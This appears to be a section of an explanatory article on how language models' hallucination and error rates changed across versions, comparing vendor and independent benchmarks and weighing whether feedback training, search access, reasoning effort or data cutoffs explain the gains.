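The reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, made about 70% fewer wrong claims per response than o3 and only 6% fewer correct ones. Cutting o3's responses to the same number of claims, at the same accuracy, would have achieved only about a fifth of that reduction in wrong claims. The faster model, gpt-5-main, improved less. Per response, it made about 0.4 fewer wrong claims than GPT-4o but also 0.9 fewer correct ones, and making fewer claims accounts for a little under half of its reduction in wrong claims.

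These models could search the web, so better searching may explain some of the improvement. The results also can't be combined with those for GPT-5.2, which come from a later test. In the first test, 4.5% of the claims by GPT-5's thinking model were wrong, and 4.8% of its responses had a major error. In the later test, the same model's share of wrong claims was lower, at 1.1%, but its share of responses with a major error was higher, at 7.3%. The two tests must have differed in their prompts, how they counted claims or what they treated as a major error.

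For the later test, OpenAI used an AI grader with web access. Like the search-based checkers used in training, this grader could miss false claims that are common on the web.

Small differences between versions may also be noise. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed the hallucination figure it had published for GPT-6 Astra after the model's launch in September 2026. A spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model and the software around it, and from one run to the next. Variation of that size could explain many of the smaller changes that companies announce, but not a fall from 53.6% to 16.7%.

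Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview emphasizes honesty, which is related to accuracy but not the same. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the card, reports that the model rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made this test harder, so the results can't be compared with those in its earlier cards. MASK measures whether a model under pressure will assert something it believes to be false, so a model with many mistaken beliefs could get a perfect score by sticking to them. Mythos Preview scored 95.4% on MASK, and Opus 4.6 scored 90.3%.

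### Outside tests

Tests by other organizations have the advantage that every company's models face the same questions, and the developer of the model doesn't choose which results to publish. They can give a very different impression of progress. Vectara, a company that sells search-based AI services, measures how often a model adds unsupported content when it summarizes a document. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5 is more trustworthy than before according to new tests* gives its results for GPT-5's launch in August 2025:

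| | Summaries with unsupported content |
|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 0.795% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 1.2% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o | 1.49% |
| GPT-4 | 1.8% |

On Vectara's summarization test, GPT-5's error rate was only about 6% lower than GPT-4o's, whereas in OpenAI's own test gpt-5-main gave 44% fewer responses with a major error. Both results may be correct, because Vectara's test measures faithfulness to a supplied document, while OpenAI's covers claims about the world. GPT-4o already did well at the first task, which left little room to improve. Two older models beat GPT-5 on summaries, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at both tasks.

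The difficulty of the questions matters even more. GPT-5.2 Thinking made wrong claims 0.8% of the time in OpenAI's test of ordinary conversations. *HalluHard* used specialist questions and checked citations more strictly, and 38.2% of the model's claims failed even with web search. Someone asking routine questions could reasonably trust the model much more than a lawyer looking for precedents could.

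AA-Omniscience is an independent test, but it measures recall of facts and doesn't measure how well a model checks its sources or writes a long answer. Some of its entries also involve more than one model. One listing for Claude Fable 5 specifies a fallback to Claude Opus 4.8, so Opus may have written some of the answers.

### Attributing the improvement to feedback

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model, the company's most powerful at its launch, to research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, without isolating the effect of feedback. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from OpenAI's largest training run, on more than 100,000 graphics processors, and was the company's first for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. Each of these factors could affect how many facts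 the model learns or how readily it guesses.

The date when a model's training data ends can also affect its error rate. *GPT 5.6 Terra* gives that model's cutoff as 16 February 2026, while Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra's as April 2026. If Astra answered a question about a March 2026 event correctly and GPT-5.6 Terra did not, the cause could be Astra's later cutoff rather than feedback training.

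Splitting the scores into right, wrong and declined answers narrows the possible causes. Terra's accuracy on AA-Omniscience barely rose, so knowledge gained from more data or a larger model is unlikely to explain why its errors fell by more than half. The main change was that it declined to answer more often. TruthRL had much the same effect on Llama 3.1 8B answering from memory. Llama's rate, measured the same way as Terra's 88% and 38%, fell from 78% to 30%, while its accuracy dropped by one point.

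That resemblance makes it plausible that OpenAI rewarded Terra for declining when it was unsure, but doesn't prove it. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, supervised fine-tuning on "I don't know" answers also cut errors by more than half, though it lowered the model's accuracy by almost seven points. A hidden instruction to decline when in doubt might have a similar effect without training.

Sol's improvement is harder to explain because more right answers could come from new facts, better use of facts the model already had, or longer reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol produced about 10–30% more output than GPT-6 Sol on Artificial Analysis' main set of tests, so at least some of its gain may come from working longer on each question.

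The most direct statement about a cause comes from Kalai and colleagues, who write in OpenAI's post on their paper that GPT-5 has significantly fewer hallucinations, "especially when reasoning". This fits the chart of ChatGPT traffic, where gpt-5-thinking had less than half as many responses with a major error as gpt-5-main. But these are separate models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The two Terra models are better evidence because each is compared with itself at different effort settings.

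None of the figures above isolates the effect of feedback training. Measuring that effect would require scores from before and after each stage of training, like those published for Tülu 3, with the same reasoning effort and search access throughout and separate counts of right, wrong and declined answers.
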